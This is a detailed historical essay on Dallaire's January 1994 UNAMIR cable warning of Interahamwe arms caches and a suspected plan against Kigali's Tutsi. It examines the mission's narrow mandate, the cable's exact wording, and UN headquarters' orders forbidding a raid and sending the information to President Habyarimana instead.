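# The January 1994 UNAMIR warning cable and the refusal to permit raids on arms caches

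## The peace agreement, the UN force and its mandate, August 1993 to January 1994

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the United Nations peacekeeping force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had told him about hidden weapons and suspected a plan to exterminate the country's Tutsi. Dallaire intended to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters forbade the raid and told him to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party the informant had accused. The genocide began three months later. The cable became known as the "genocide fax", and people still argue over whether the force had the authority to act on it, and over what an officer should do when ordered not to act on evidence of grave harm. Both arguments start from the terms of the force's deployment.

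### The war and the genocide

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement made up mainly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda and began a civil war with Habyarimana's government. Fighting resumed in February 1993 despite several cease-fires, and by March the war had driven some 900,000 people, about 13 per cent of the population, from their homes.

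The two sides signed a peace agreement in Arusha, Tanzania, on 4 August 1993. Under the Arusha Agreement, their armies would merge and a transitional government would run the country until elections. Habyarimana would remain president. His party, the MRND, would hold five ministries and the RPF another five. Smaller parties would hold the rest, and one of them would supply the prime minister. The MRND's youth organisation, the Interahamwe, became an armed militia.

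On 6 April 1994 missiles brought down Habyarimana's plane. Over about 100 days, soldiers, militiamen and many ordinary civilians killed Tutsi across the country, along with Hutu who opposed the extremists. Estimates of the dead vary, partly because they do not all cover the same victims. The Independent Inquiry into the UN's conduct put the number at approximately 800,000 (United Nations, 1999). The National Security Archive (2014) gives a range of 500,000 to a million. The International Crisis Group estimates 800,000 to one million (Peace Accords Matrix, *Arusha Accord*). Human Rights Watch's estimate of at least half a million covers only Tutsi (Cahn, 1999, *Several Nations, U.N. Could Have*).

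A week after the signing at Arusha, before it planned its force, the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had visited Rwanda in April 1993. Ndiaye had found massacres and many other grave abuses. In the cases of communal violence he learned of, the victims were overwhelmingly Tutsi, "targeted solely because of their membership of a certain ethnic group". He cited the 1948 Genocide Convention, which defines the crime by the intent to destroy a group as such, but said he could not yet judge whether the term applied. He warned of a serious risk of genocide and recommended steps to prevent further massacres. According to the United Nations inquiry, the key people in the UN system seem largely to have ignored him.

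Anyone at the UN who had read him would have known by the autumn of 1993 that an allegation of organised killing of Tutsi was plausible.

### Consent and command

The new force, the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), was what UN officials call a Chapter VI mission. Chapter VI of the UN Charter deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VII allows the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, to impose measures on those who refuse them, including by military force. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, so "Chapter VI mission" is shorthand for one that the parties consent to and whose troops use force mainly in self-defence.

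The UN Security Council's *Resolution 872 (1993)*, which created UNAMIR on 5 October 1993, cites neither Chapter VI nor Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but its wording leaves little doubt that the mission lacked Chapter VII powers. The UN was to help carry out the peace agreement at the parties' request and "under peaceful conditions with the full cooperation of all the parties". One of those parties was the government, whose leading political party had a militia. If UNAMIR had moved against the militia, the government could have accused it of taking sides and stopped cooperating, and without Chapter VII powers the mission would have had no means of compelling it.

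The Security Council set the mandate, and the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was responsible for carrying it out. The Department of Peacekeeping Operations in New York (Headquarters, from here on) directed missions on his behalf. Kofi Annan led the department, with Iqbal Riza as his deputy and the Canadian general Maurice Baril as military adviser. Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, a former foreign minister of Cameroon, led the whole mission from Kigali, Rwanda's capital, as Special Representative of the Secretary-General. Dallaire, as Force Commander, led the troops and answered to Booh Booh.

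Only the Council could widen the mandate, but headquarters could interpret it, and a Force Commander who disagreed with the interpretation had no regular channel of his own to the Council. Dallaire landed in Kigali on 22 October, but Booh Booh did not arrive until 23 November, so the mission spent its first month without a Special Representative there.

### Three texts on weapons

Between August and October 1993 the task that would matter most in January, finding illegal weapons and taking them away, shrank twice.

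| Text | Weapons in civilian hands | Security in Kigali |
|---|---|---|
| Arusha Agreement, 4 August | The force assists in the "tracking of arms caches" throughout the country and in recovering all weapons that civilians had received or illegally acquired | The force determines the security arrangements, with the aim of making the city a neutral zone |
| Secretary-General's plan, 24 September | The force assists in arms recovery in Kigali and the demilitarised zone, through checkpoints and patrols | The force prepares the establishment of a secure area |
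| Resolution 872, 5 October | No mention of arms recovery | The force contributes to the city's security, among other things "within a weapons-secure area established by the parties" |

The Arusha Agreement set out the tasks that the government and the RPF hoped a neutral force would take on, including guaranteeing security for the whole country, but it could not bind the UN. The two parties also assumed that the force could arrive in about a month, although UN officials had told them well before they signed that this was unrealistic.

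Boutros-Ghali's plan was more modest, but it still included recovering weapons in the two places where UNAMIR would have infantry. In an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Rwanda* (1993), he described the mission's purpose as helping to create a climate in which a transitional government could take office and function safely, and recovering weapons was one way to do this.

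The Council then removed arms recovery altogether and changed who would create the secure zone. Under the phrase "established by the parties", the government and the RPF had to agree on how to control weapons in Kigali, and UNAMIR would contribute to security within whatever arrangement they reached. They set up the zone on 24 December. The words "among other things" (*inter alia* in the original) still gave UNAMIR a broader role in the security of the city in general, which left room for the later argument over what the mandate allowed.

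UNAMIR kept the power to investigate, on its own initiative, breaches of the Agreement's protocol on merging the two armies. Under the resolution, it was then to pursue the matter with the party responsible and report to the Secretary-General.

### Who narrowed the mandate

The clearest evidence points to the United States. France wrote the first draft and gave it to the other permanent members of the Council in late September. According to the US State Department's *Evening Notes 9/27* (1993), an internal summary of the day's business, that draft still had the force "guaranteeing overall security in the country". Washington had not yet settled its position and wanted cost figures before discussing the mission seriously.

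Susan Rice, then on the US National Security Council staff, described the bargain that followed in an email of 4 October, which the Clinton Presidential Library released together with the US State Department notes. The State Department and the Pentagon had agreed to support the resolution. The military chiefs had accepted looser wording on whether the force would consist of armed battalions or unarmed observers, in exchange for "absolute clarity" that this would be a traditional, "pacific" Chapter VI operation.

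Two days later, after the resolution had passed, Rice corrected a *New York Times* report for a colleague, explaining that the resolution did not mention the UN disarming anyone. She said the Americans had worried about the UN "disarming the population in Kigali, particularly civilians", because it would have to establish a weapons-secure zone. She had no objection to soldiers of the two armies giving up their weapons voluntarily at assembly points.

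Rice did not say who wrote the words "established by the parties", and part of her email remains secret. But the words address her worry so exactly that American pressure is by far the most likely explanation. Her distinction also failed to account for the Interahamwe, whose members were civilians, many of them in Kigali. Nobody expected them to report to an assembly point, and the mission now had no explicit task concerning their weapons.

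Events in Somalia were a large part of the reason for American caution. On 5 June 1993, after UN troops had inspected weapons stores in Mogadishu, Somali militiamen ambushed Pakistani peacekeepers and killed 24 of them (23 or 25 in some accounts). On 3 and 4 October, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in the same city, along with a Malaysian peacekeeper in the column sent to rescue the Americans. A mortar round killed another American on 6 October, which is why some totals are 19. The Americans served under US command, though they are often miscounted as UN peacekeepers.

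The vote on Rwanda came the day after that battle ended. The battle cannot be the whole explanation, since Washington was already hesitating over the mission a week earlier. But the last time a UN force had hunted for a militia's weapons, it had ended in disaster, and the officials who dealt with Dallaire's cable in January had also lived through that.

The Council adopted the resolution by fifteen votes to none. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Eighty-Eighth Meeting* (1993), the American delegate, Walker, welcomed a "tightly focused mandate" and promised to keep working to reduce costs and personnel. David Hannay, for Britain, warned that the UN could not impose peace on parties unwilling to compromise. Before the vote, Rwanda's foreign minister, Anastase Gasana, speaking for both the government and the RPF, told the Council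 that they found the Secretary-General's report "perfectly acceptable" and asked mainly for speed.

Not everyone in the room understood the text the same way. Cape Verde's delegate listed disarmament among UNAMIR's tasks. Walker himself closed by calling on the UN and its members to help Rwanda begin "the process of disarmament and demobilization", a line that Rice thought "perhaps rather clumsy".

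### The draft rules of engagement

On 23 November, the day Booh Booh reached Kigali, Dallaire sent Headquarters draft rules of engagement for UNAMIR, setting out when its troops could use force, and asked for approval. Paragraph 17 went well beyond self-defence. It said that ethnically or politically motivated crimes, such as executions and attacks on refugees or displaced people, would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them". Human Rights Watch's 1999 history of the genocide quotes a further provision, that the force "will take the necessary action to prevent any crime against humanity".

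A soldier can halt an execution only while someone is carrying it out, but preventing a crime against humanity could include a step taken weeks ahead, such as seizing the weapons that a militia meant to use. However, "necessary action" need not mean force, and rules of engagement govern how soldiers carry out the tasks they already have, so they cannot give a mission a task that the Council has withheld.

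The United Nations inquiry found that Headquarters never formally answered, so Dallaire had neither an approval to rely on nor a refusal to contest. Paragraph 17 was also hard to reconcile with the bargain Washington had struck seven weeks earlier, and a formal reply would have forced somebody to address the difficulty. Human Rights Watch treats the paragraph as part of the rules that applied to the force, but reports that from January Headquarters repeatedly insisted on a narrow reading of both the rules and the mandate.

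### Troops, equipment and information

Dallaire, then chief military observer of a small UN mission on the Uganda–Rwanda border, led a reconnaissance team to Rwanda from 19 to 31 August and estimated that UNAMIR would need about 4,500 troops. According to the inquiry's conclusions, officials in New York cut the number before the Council saw it. They had reason to think that the Council would not accept the original figure, because the United States had suggested sending 100 soldiers and France thought 1,000 would be enough.

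On 15 September, a joint delegation of the government and the RPF asked Boutros-Ghali for 4,260 troops. He replied that even if the Council agreed, the troops would take at least two or three months to arrive, and Rwandans would have to rely on themselves in the meantime. He mentioned the demands that Somalia and Bosnia were placing on the UN, and the organization's financial crisis.

Boutros-Ghali proposed a peak of 2,548 military personnel, a little over half of the estimate. A United Nations background paper on the mission (1996) sets out his four phases. UNAMIR would have 1,428 troops by the time the transitional government took office, grow to 2,548, shrink to about 1,240 while the armies merged, and then shrink to about 930 before the elections. The Council authorised only the first contingent, made later deployments depend on a review of progress, and asked Boutros-Ghali to look for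 ways to reduce the maximum. Belgium and Bangladesh together supplied the infantry battalion for Kigali, which was complete in early December.

Dallaire's staff had planned to make up for small numbers with mobility. Brent Beardsley, his military assistant, said in a 2013 interview with the National Security Archive that the "real meat" of the force was to be a rapid reaction company with about 16 helicopters and 16 armoured carriers. The company never came, though some vehicles and aircraft did. Eight armoured carriers reached Kigali at the end of January 1994, and all of them broke down within days of the start of the genocide. Two helicopters arrived around the end of March, with civilian crews who flew them away on the first morning of the genocide.

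In reports to New York collected by the National Security Archive, Booh Booh and Dallaire complained day after day in January of too few vehicles and radios. Almost nobody except the Belgians and some observers had flak jackets, though the mission thought grenade attacks likely. The armoured carriers were in Dar es Salaam, and on 11 January UNAMIR reported that it could not fetch them because nobody in the Bangladeshi contingent had the right driving licence. The weekly report of that day, when Dallaire also sent his cable, described the mission as "barely at the minimum viable level".

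These shortages made any operation riskier and gave Headquarters a reason for caution unrelated to the mandate. They do not show that UNAMIR was unable to raid a single cache, since the Belgian troops were better equipped than the rest of the force and were already in the city.

The peace process was stalling. In late October, army officers in neighbouring Burundi killed the country's elected Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye, and refugees crossed into Rwanda. Violent incidents in Rwanda killed about 60 people in November and December. In early December James Jonah, the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, met Habyarimana and, on Boutros-Ghali's oral instructions, warned him that the UN had information about planned killings of the opposition and would not tolerate them. Habyarimana denied the allegation. Jonah told the United Nations inquiry that Boutros-Ghali had not said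 where the information came from.

An RPF battalion moved into Kigali at the end of December, as the Arusha Agreement provided, and on 5 January Habyarimana took the oath as transitional president. The parties could not agree on who should sit in the government and the assembly, so neither body took office. On 30 December Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council that the parties, despite signs of intransigence, were still showing good will, and on 6 January the Council endorsed his plan to deploy UNAMIR's second battalion early.

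UNAMIR had little means of checking that judgement because it had no intelligence unit. The Belgian contingent ran a small intelligence operation of its own, and one of its officers, Lieutenant Marc Nees, was reporting on meetings around Habyarimana as early as November. Foreign embassies in Kigali had military attachés and better sources, but according to Human Rights Watch their diplomats rarely shared what they knew. "They would never pass that information on to me, ever," Dallaire later told the Canadian press. He relied largely on the Belgians and on Rwandans willing to talk for news of the militia's plans.

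## The informant's report and the cable of 11 January 1994

Faustin Twagiramungu, the prime minister designate of the stalled transitional government, was one Rwandan willing to talk. He led the Mouvement démocratique républicain (MDR), the main opposition inside Rwanda to Habyarimana's MRND. In January 1994 he came to Dallaire's office to say that a leading member of the Interahamwe wanted to speak to UNAMIR.

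Dallaire described the visit ten years later to the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the UN court that tried leaders of the genocide. *Annexe 46 : L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire* reprints his testimony in French. Dallaire recalled Twagiramungu telling him that the man was deeply worried about plans to exterminate the Tutsi and did not want to take part in them. Twagiramungu vouched for the information and said that UNAMIR could check it.

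Dallaire gave the task to Colonel Luc Marchal, the Belgian who commanded UNAMIR's Kigali sector. UNAMIR officers met the informant on the afternoon of Monday 10 January, according to *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014), an introduction to the National Security Archive's documents on the case. Late that night Marchal went to Dallaire's residence and briefed him. UNAMIR knew the informant as "Jean-Pierre"; his full name was Jean-Pierre Abubakar Turatsinze.

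Dallaire never met the informant. The Archive's blog, Unredacted, reports that the two men met on 10 January, but Dallaire told the tribunal that he had had no contact with him and had left the meetings to Marchal and a few other officers. So he wrote his cable from Marchal's account of what the informant had said.

The go-between was Charles Ntazinda, a senior foreign ministry official related to the informant by marriage. Like Twagiramungu, he belonged to the MDR, which stood to gain from anything that discredited the MRND. This was a reason to check the information, though it does not make it false. Headquarters could not have known of the party connection on the first evening, because Dallaire identified Twagiramungu only as a "very very important government politician". Booh Booh told New York who he was the next day.

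### A cable dated the day after it arrived

Dallaire dated the cable 11 January by Kigali time, which is seven hours ahead of New York in January. It reached New York at 6:45 p.m. on Monday 10 January, when it was 1:45 a.m. on Tuesday in Kigali. Headquarters replied that same evening, so its reply is dated a day earlier than the cable. Some lists of the documents put both under 10 January.

### What Dallaire wrote

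Dallaire's *Request for Protection of Informant* (1994) is two pages long. It has twelve paragraphs, numbered 1 to 13 with no 12, and does not contain the word "genocide". Dallaire first explained how contact with the informant came about, and described him as a "top level trainer" in the Interahamwe.

Dallaire then described the demonstrations of Saturday 8 January, which the informant said he had run. Opposition deputies were coming to parliament for ceremonies that day, and the organisers intended to assassinate them on their way in or out. They also hoped to draw the RPF battalion living in the parliament complex into a fight with the demonstrators and so start a civil war. The demonstrators were also to provoke Belgian soldiers and, if the soldiers used force, kill "a number of them" to make sure that Belgium withdrew from Rwanda. Dallaire reported no such killings that day and did not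 say whether the organisers meant to try again.

According to the informant, 48 Rwandan army para-commandos and a few gendarmes had joined the crowd in plain clothes, along with at least one MRND minister and the sub-prefect of Kigali. The army and the Interahamwe had supplied radio communications. UNAMIR had its own evidence that the day had been violent. The United Nations inquiry found that when Booh Booh and Dallaire saw Habyarimana later that week, they complained that demonstrators had harassed the mission's civilian staff and attacked Rwandans "all belonging to one ethnic group".

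The informant said that he had once served in the president's security, that the MRND paid him 150,000 Rwandan francs a month to train the militia, and that he dealt directly with the army's chief of staff and the president of the MRND for money and supplies.

The informant said the Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men in army camps outside the capital and had scattered them through Kigali in groups of 40. He said he had trained 300 people himself since UNAMIR deployed, in three-week courses on discipline, weapons, explosives, close combat and tactics.

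The cable became famous for its sixth paragraph. In it, Dallaire reported that the militia's main purpose had once been to protect Kigali from the RPF, but that since UNAMIR's arrival the informant had received orders to register all the Tutsi in the city. "He suspects it is for their extermination," Dallaire wrote, adding that the informant had given the example that his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes.

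The informant said he opposed the RPF but could not support the killing of innocent people. He believed Habyarimana did not fully control every part of his old party, so it was unclear how much of this the president had ordered or knew about.

The informant offered to lead UNAMIR to a cache of at least 135 weapons. He had already handed out another 110, 35 of them with ammunition, and could say where they were. The weapons were G3 and AK-47 rifles from the army. He was ready to go to the cache that night if UNAMIR would protect him, his wife and their four children.

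Dallaire planned to act at dawn on Wednesday 12 January, which he thought offered the best chance of success and the best moment to influence the political negotiations. The informant had warned that if the political deadlock ended, fighting might resume, with violence on the day of the swearing-in that the UN was working towards or the day after.

Dallaire recommended protecting the informant and evacuating him from Rwanda. He had not yet approached any embassy, but thought one might shelter the man in Kigali under diplomatic immunity before he and his family left the country. In *Annexe 46*, Dallaire recalls that he was strongly inclined to protect the man, but that informers had penetrated his own office and he could not have kept the man's presence secret.

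### What the informant knew and what he suspected

Most of the cable concerns the informant's own actions and the orders he had received. He said he had run the demonstrations, trained men, handed out rifles and been ordered to register Tutsi. He might have been lying or exaggerating, but he was claiming direct knowledge. The figure of 1,700 is less certain because it covers far more men than the 300 he said he had trained, and Dallaire did not explain how the informant knew it.

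The informant inferred that the militia wanted the names in order to exterminate the people listed. He did not claim that anyone had told him the purpose, or that he had seen a plan or heard a date. The figure of 1,000 deaths in 20 minutes was also an estimate of what his men could do, and he did not say that anyone had ordered them to do it.

The informant had good grounds for this inference. The order, as he described it, covered every Tutsi in the city. It went to an organisation that was training men in close combat and handing out rifles, in a country where Ndiaye had documented massacres of Tutsi the year before. The militia could have had another use for a list, such as finding people it suspected of helping the RPF, and ICTR judges later gave weight to that possibility.

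The cable becomes less cautious as it goes on. One paragraph after reporting the suspicion, Dallaire wrote that the informant "disagrees with anti-Tutsi extermination", as though such a plan were known to exist. Later accounts tend to follow the second wording. Dobbs, for example, introduces the cable as a warning of an "anti-Tutsi extermination" plot, although he later examines the informant's reliability at length.

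### The numbers

The cache and the weapons already distributed come to 245 firearms, about one for every seven of the 1,700 men. Dallaire gave 135 as a minimum for the cache, and there may have been other caches that the informant did not mention that day. But only 35 of the distributed weapons had ammunition, and the cable does not record whether there was any in the cache.

A successful raid on the cache would therefore have seized a little over half of the firearms in the report. It would not have affected the men, their training or any lists of names. Recovering the other 110 firearms would have required further searches, using whatever details the informant could give.

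A similar rough calculation can test the claim about 1,000 deaths in 20 minutes. At 40 men to a group, 1,700 men make 42 or 43 groups, so each group would have to kill about 24 people, or slightly more than one a minute. With six rifles to a group, that is conceivable if all the groups attack at the same time and already know where their victims live. They could get that information from a register of the city's Tutsi, so the two claims are more alarming together than separately.

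The phrase "his personnel" is ambiguous. If the informant meant only the 300 people he had trained, each group of 40 would have to kill about 133 people, or between six and seven a minute. That is hard to believe unless the victims were already gathered in one place. Dallaire told the tribunal that the claim left him worried about how many Interahamwe there must be to carry out a massacre on that scale.

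### Dallaire's doubts

Dallaire wrote that he had "certain reservations on the suddenness of the change of heart" that had brought the informant to UNAMIR. He could not fully exclude a trap, possibly one meant to set up Twagiramungu, the prime minister designate. He did not explain how it would work, but if UNAMIR had raided a building on Twagiramungu's word and found nothing, Twagiramungu would have appeared to be using peacekeepers against his rivals.

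Because of these doubts, he planned to investigate before committing troops. He would meet Twagiramungu on Tuesday morning to make sure Twagiramungu understood what he was involved in. Late that day, UNAMIR would reconnoitre the cache and plan the raid in detail.

He later told the ICTR, in testimony that Dobbs quotes, that he had acted largely on instinct and on "information which had not yet been corroborated". He also said that this was the first time UNAMIR had been able to verify such information. That is a fair argument for at least the reconnaissance, because a mission with no intelligence unit had few other ways to check whether its source was telling the truth. But finding the rifles would have confirmed only the source's claim that the militia had weapons, and perhaps that the army had supplied them, not his account of what the militia intended to do with them.

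### An intention, not a request

Dallaire did not ask New York for permission to raid the cache in this cable, although many accounts say he did. He wrote, "It is our intention to take action within the next 36 hours." The words "urgently requests guidance" appear in the next paragraph and refer to protecting and evacuating the informant, which he said his headquarters had no UN experience of doing. The subject line also mentions only protection. The United Nations inquiry likewise read the cable as seeking guidance about the informant but not about the raid.

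Dallaire gave the same account under questioning at the ICTR on 20 January 2004. In the transcript in *Annexe 46*, he says he knew he was within his mandate and simply wanted to inform his superiors, who could intervene. Reporters covering that day's hearing nevertheless wrote that he had asked for permission. An Agence France-Presse story in The Washington Times (2004) described a cable "seeking permission" to raid suspected caches. The Mail & Guardian's *UN 'hampered' efforts to prevent Rwanda genocide* (2004), drawing on the Hirondelle news agency, said he asked permission for raids across the whole country, although the cable dealt with weapons in or near Kigali. Neither story quotes Dallaire using the word "permission".

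Dobbs uses both versions, writing in his summary that UN officials rejected a "request for authority" and further down that Dallaire told his superiors what he was planning to do. *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, an encyclopedia entry that reprints the cable, says he informed New York of his plans, which is closer to the cable's text.

The mistake is understandable, because UNAMIR did begin to ask soon afterwards. On 11 January, after Headquarters told the mission to hold off, Booh Booh requested guidance on the whole situation, and in February he and Dallaire explicitly sought approval for searches. It is natural, when summarising the three months in a sentence, to write that Dallaire asked and New York refused.

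Whether Dallaire was asking permission or giving notice affects how one judges both him and Headquarters. Because he had given notice, he did not have to wait for an answer, and the raid could have gone ahead if New York had stayed silent. Headquarters had about 28 hours, including one working day, to stop him between the cable's arrival and dawn on Wednesday in Kigali. Asking would also have meant conceding that the raid needed special approval, when he believed that his mandate already covered it.

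Dallaire told his superiors what he planned to do, when, and on whose information, and he included his reasons for doubting that information. He closed with "Peux ce que veux. Allons-y", which Dobbs translates as "Where there's a will, there's a way. Let's go." Dobbs reads the line as an attempt to win New York's approval, and it does suggest that Dallaire hoped for encouragement, even if he did not think he needed consent.

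### Addressed to Baril alone

Dallaire sent the cable to Baril, the military adviser in New York and a fellow Canadian. Booh Booh, the head of the mission and Dallaire's superior in Kigali, had not yet heard about the planned raid. Dallaire wrote that he would inform him "first thing in morning to ensure his support".

This cable took an unusual route. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum lists eleven cables about the informant and the weapons from January and February 1994, and nearly all the others passed between Booh Booh and Annan. The hour and the short deadline may explain why Dallaire did not wait. Still, he wanted the raid to serve a political purpose as well as a military one, and Booh Booh was responsible for the negotiations that Dallaire hoped to influence.

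According to the United Nations inquiry, Annan and Riza saw the cable at Headquarters as well as Baril, as did Hedi Annabi, who ran the department's Africa section. James Jonah, who had warned Habyarimana about planned killings a month earlier, told the inquiry that he did not see it when it arrived. A copy went into the files of Boutros-Ghali's office, but Boutros-Ghali said that nobody showed it to him until later. Headquarters addressed its first reply to Booh Booh that evening.

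## New York's orders and the meeting with President Habyarimana, 10 to 14 January

That first reply, cable UNAMIR 74, stopped everything Dallaire had planned to do over the next day and a half. Riza signed it in Annan's name. According to the United Nations inquiry, he told Booh Booh that the information was cause for concern but contained certain inconsistencies, and asked for his considered assessment and recommendations. UNAMIR was to take "no reconnaissance or other action", and was not to respond to the informant's request for protection, until Headquarters gave clear guidance.

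Headquarters wrote to Booh Booh, which returned the matter to the normal chain of command that Dallaire had bypassed. The ban on reconnaissance is hard to reconcile with the request for an assessment, because inspecting the cache was the most direct way to test the informant's story. Riza may have feared that soldiers on reconnaissance would walk into the trap that Dallaire had mentioned, but the ban left Booh Booh to assess the informant mainly by asking other people about him.

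Dallaire and Booh Booh's political adviser, Abdul Kabia, met Twagiramungu, who said he had "total, repeat total, confidence" in the informant's honesty and motives. This was weak corroboration, since Twagiramungu had put the informant in touch with UNAMIR. Booh Booh passed on Twagiramungu's assurance to Annan in cable MIR 79 on 11 January, adding that the informant had only 24 to 48 hours before he had to distribute the weapons.

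In the cable's seventh paragraph, Booh Booh wrote that Dallaire was ready to proceed with reconnaissance, rehearsal and then an operation "using overwhelming force". Dallaire would call it off if he saw signs of undue risk at any point during the preparations. Soldiers can use overwhelming force to avoid a fight, because badly outnumbered defenders tend to give up, but officials thinking of Somalia could easily have taken the phrase to mean that a fight was likely. Booh Booh described the plan and asked for guidance, but nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests that he argued for the raid himself.

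### The second order

Headquarters answered later that day with UNAMIR 100. It was again sent in Annan's name and signed by Riza, but this time it was addressed to Dallaire as well as Booh Booh. *The UN's response*, a page from the American television documentary series Frontline, reprints all eight paragraphs.

Some archive lists reverse the sender and recipient of these cables. Cables numbered "UNAMIR" went from New York to the mission, and those numbered "MIR" went from the mission to New York. The document list that accompanies Dobbs's introduction wrongly names Booh Booh as the sender of both orders and Annan as the recipient. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables identifies them correctly, and its *Transcript Annex II* also gives Annan as the author of UNAMIR 100.

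Headquarters refused the operation, saying it "clearly goes beyond the mandate entrusted to UNAMIR under resolution 872". The order relied on the resolution alone and did not mention Chapter VI, although Riza and many others have since explained the refusal by saying that UNAMIR had a Chapter VI mandate. The legal question was therefore what the Council's words about Kigali allowed, and UNAMIR and Headquarters argued over that in the following weeks.

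The remaining instructions applied only if Booh Booh and Dallaire were convinced that the information was "absolutely reliable". Dallaire probably was not, since he had written about his reservations less than a day earlier and nobody from UNAMIR had yet seen the weapons. He and Booh Booh carried out the instructions anyway.

They were to request an urgent meeting with Habyarimana and tell him that the Interahamwe was training and deploying "subversive groups" in Kigali and supplying them with weapons. They were to describe this as a threat to the peace process and a clear violation of both the Arusha Agreement and the weapons-secure area. The list of activities was not meant to be exhaustive, but it omitted the most serious points in Dallaire's cable: the registration of Tutsi, its suspected purpose, and the plan to kill Belgian soldiers.

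Booh Booh and Dallaire were to assume that Habyarimana did not know about these activities. They were to insist that he stop them immediately and report within 48 hours on what he had done, including the recovery of weapons already distributed. They were to warn him that if any violence occurred in Kigali, they would have to take the information to the Security Council, investigate who was responsible and make recommendations.

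Before seeing Habyarimana, they were to inform the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States and suggest that the envoys consider a similar démarche, or formal diplomatic approach. Riza later said he had left out Tanzania, despite its leading role in the Arusha talks, because this was a matter for the Security Council, where France and the United States had seats. He thought the reasons for including Belgium were obvious.

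Headquarters said the mandate did not allow UNAMIR to protect the informant, but told Booh Booh and Dallaire to assure Twagiramungu that they would not reveal the informant's identity. This promise was difficult to keep while confronting the accused with his information, because the more exactly UNAMIR described the militia's activities, the easier it would be for the militia's leaders to work out who had talked.

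UNAMIR officers told the informant on 20 January that he would not get asylum. He continued to meet them. But according to Dobbs, when they asked to see the lists of Tutsi he said he had compiled, he replied, "Where is my security?" UNAMIR therefore also lost a chance to check the most important claim in the cable because he was refused protection.

In the last paragraph, Headquarters allowed Booh Booh and Dallaire to consult it again if they had "major problems" with the guidance. But it stressed that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything "that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". This objection was much broader than the legal one, because a raid within the mandate could still lead to the use of force. Dallaire could therefore have won the argument about resolution 872 and still been refused permission.

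### Who decided, and who knew

Riza told a conference in The Hague in June 2014 that Baril had brought the cable to his office and that the two men had discussed it with Annabi for some hours. He thought that Isel Rivero, the desk officer for Rwanda, was also there, and probably Lamin Sise, the department's legal officer. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum holds an annotated transcript of the conference.

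Annan was in New York, but Riza was supervising the mission. In a 1999 Frontline interview, *Iqbal Riza*, Riza said that he had decided on the instructions himself and must have briefed Annan "the following day or maybe a day or two later". Annan then supported the decision. If Riza's memory is right, at least the first order went out in Annan's name before Annan knew about the cable. The inquiry lists Annan among the officials who received the cable but does not record when he received it.

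Marrack Goulding, who like Jonah was an under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the inquiry that he had not seen the cable when it arrived. Riza said that Boutros-Ghali's office, on the 38th floor of the UN building, often sent instructions after reading a cable. This time it sent none, and he took that to mean that the department's handling was acceptable. Boutros-Ghali said he had not seen the cable, so Riza may have inferred approval from someone who did not know about it.

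The department did not take the cable to the Security Council either. Riza said that he and his colleagues had doubts about the information, wanted to hear Habyarimana's reaction first, and expected Paris and Washington to tell their own delegations. He also said that Boutros-Ghali required all contact with the Council to go through his personal representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan. "So we were stymied," Riza said, according to *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on the conference. He conceded that it may have been a mistake not to go to the Council anyway.

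Hannay, who had been Britain's ambassador, called Boutros-Ghali's rule "completely disastrous". He also pointed out that Rwanda had joined the Council on 1 January, so its ambassador would have heard any ordinary briefing, denied everything and reported back to Kigali. This cannot have been much of a reason for silence, however, because Headquarters was already sending Booh Booh and Dallaire to tell Rwanda's president.

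Boutros-Ghali later wrote that Gharekhan had briefed the Council on 12 January about UNAMIR's reports. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador and the Council's president that month, did not recall such a briefing, and the transcript's editors found no evidence that the cable came up that day.

The former ambassadors disagreed about whether a briefing would have helped. Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria thought the great powers would have been just as reluctant to act. Hannay was certain only that the information would have leaked, which he suspected would have been a good thing. Publicity could apply pressure without more troops or a new mandate.

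### Riza's defence of the refusal

Riza told Frontline that when Dallaire proposed the raid, the reaction was "Not Somalia, again." He said the Americans there had died in an attempt to recover arms, "precisely what we faced in Rwanda", but they had actually been trying to capture militia leaders. The closer parallel was the ambush of Pakistani peacekeepers in June 1993, after an inspection of weapons stores. Riza did not want casualties to wreck the Rwanda mission as they had wrecked the one in Somalia.

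When the interviewer suggested that Riza had really been trying not to irritate the Americans, he replied, "Absolutely not." But the two motives are hard to separate. The Somalia mission was collapsing largely because the United States had decided to leave after its losses, and UNAMIR also depended on American support in the Security Council.

In The Hague, he gave a more concrete military reason. UNAMIR had just over 2,000 troops spread across the country, while he put the Rwandan army at 40,000 to 50,000. The army had overwhelming strength in Kigali and could have attacked the peacekeepers. Dallaire, who was also present, said he had known there was a risk but did not share the fear of a trap. He had hoped that hitting the extremists would unsettle them, lead them to make more mistakes and pressure them to return to negotiations.

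Riza's worry was reasonable. A surprise raid on one cache might well have succeeded, but UNAMIR, scattered and poorly equipped, would then have had to face the army's response. This is a much weaker argument against reconnaissance than against the raid.

Riza also argued that the UN had to borrow its troops from governments, which lent them only for the tasks in the mandate. The interviewer objected that one of those tasks was to make Kigali a weapons-secure area, which was what Dallaire was trying to do. Riza answered that Dallaire was there to help the parties secure the city, "not go and recover weapons himself". When the interviewer pointed out that the parties themselves might be hiding the weapons, Riza said this was why the UN had gone to the President.

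That answer shows the weakness of the arrangement. The mandate was based on the assumption that the parties wanted to control weapons, and gave Headquarters no obvious course if one party was secretly distributing them. Complaining to the head of the accused party was consistent with the mandate, but could work only if he was willing and able to act.

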